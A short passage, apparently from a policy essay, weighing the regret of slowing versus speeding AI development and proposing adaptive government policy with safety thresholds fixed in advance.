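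The comparison is harder when both choices could be disastrous. Slowing AI might forgo medical advances that would save many lives, while speeding it up might cause extinction, so each choice has a large regret and the answer again depends on which hazards the analyst includes. A policy that can change may then be better. A government could begin with a small safety programme and commit in advance to expanding it, or to slowing AI development, if the speed of research or the number of serious incidents passed a set level. It would have to choose those levels before the boom, when companies and voters had less to lose. This approach works only if warning signs appear before the catastrophe, so the government would still need to fund in advance any protection that takes years to build.
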